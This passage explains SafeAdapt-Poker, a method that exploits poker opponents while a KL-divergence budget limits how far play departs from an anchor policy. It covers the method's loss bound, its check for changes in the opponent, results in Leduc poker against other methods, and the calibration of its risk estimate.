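Hu and colleagues designed SafeAdapt-Poker to exploit opponents at limited risk. It starts from a fixed policy, the *anchor*, and limits how far the agent can depart from it over a whole session. In Leduc poker, a small game with a six-card deck, the anchor is close to an equilibrium.

At each decision, the program considers several mixtures of the anchor and a policy adapted to the opponent. One model estimates the risk that each mixture will do worse than the anchor by more than a set tolerance. Another estimates how valuable the remaining budget would be later in the session. The program excludes mixtures whose risk is too high and chooses, from the rest, the one with the largest expected gain after subtracting the value of the budget it would use.

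The cost of a departure is its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the anchor. If the anchor chooses between two actions with equal probability, changing this to 60/40 costs about 0.02, while 90/10 costs about 0.37. When the budget runs out, the agent returns to the anchor. If payoffs for the session lie between −U and U, a total budget of B guarantees that

difference in expected payoff from the anchor ≤ U × √(2B)

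A budget of 0.02 therefore limits the expected loss to 0.2U. This holds even if the belief about the opponent is completely wrong.

The program also compares the opponent's recent actions with its earlier ones, and returns to the anchor when they differ too much. This check can detect an opponent that changes its style, but not one that plays in the same unfamiliar way from the first hand.

The table shows results in Leduc poker relative to the anchor. It includes a search method from Liu, Wu and colleagues' *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement*, which also aims to exploit opponents without taking large risks. Recovery is the number of hands after the opponent changes before the agent is again consistently ahead of the anchor.

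| Method | Gain against weak opponents | Change against worst opponent | Recovery (hands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted best response | +0.1102 | −0.1846 | 44.6 |
| Restricted Nash response | +0.0412 | −0.0417 | 28.2 |
| Data-biased response | +0.0493 | −0.0539 | 26.8 |
| Liu and colleagues' search | +0.0558 | −0.0346 | 19.4 |
| SafeAdapt-Poker | +0.0718 | −0.0126 | 8.9 |

SafeAdapt-Poker kept about 65% of the best response's gain, and its worst loss was about 7% of the best response's. The budget was responsible for much of this result. Removing it raised the gain to 0.1037 but also raised the loss against the worst opponent to 0.0915. Removing only the check for changes in the opponent raised the loss against the worst opponent to 0.0358 and slowed recovery to 24.9 hands. In a simplified version of no-limit Texas hold'em, SafeAdapt-Poker again gained more and lost less than the other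 methods tested.

The budget doesn't need a calibrated belief, but deciding when to spend it depends on the estimated risk of loss. Hu and colleagues measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.032 for this estimate, compared with 0.059 for an ordinary classifier. An estimate based only on the uncertainty of several independent output layers, a form of ensemble that takes little compute, had an ECE of 0.091. It ranked risky departures above harmless ones in 72% of pairs, compared with 88% for the full model.

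These figures concern whether a departure would have lost too much, not the calibration of a belief about the opponent's type. This target is more convenient because a simulator can calculate it even against an opponent that fits no known type. In the first example, this would mean directly estimating the chance of losing 20 points, without first deciding whether the opponent is A or B. The estimate still depends on the opponents used for calibration, and Hu and colleagues warn that their statistical check on the risk of loss can become less reliable against opponents unlike those.
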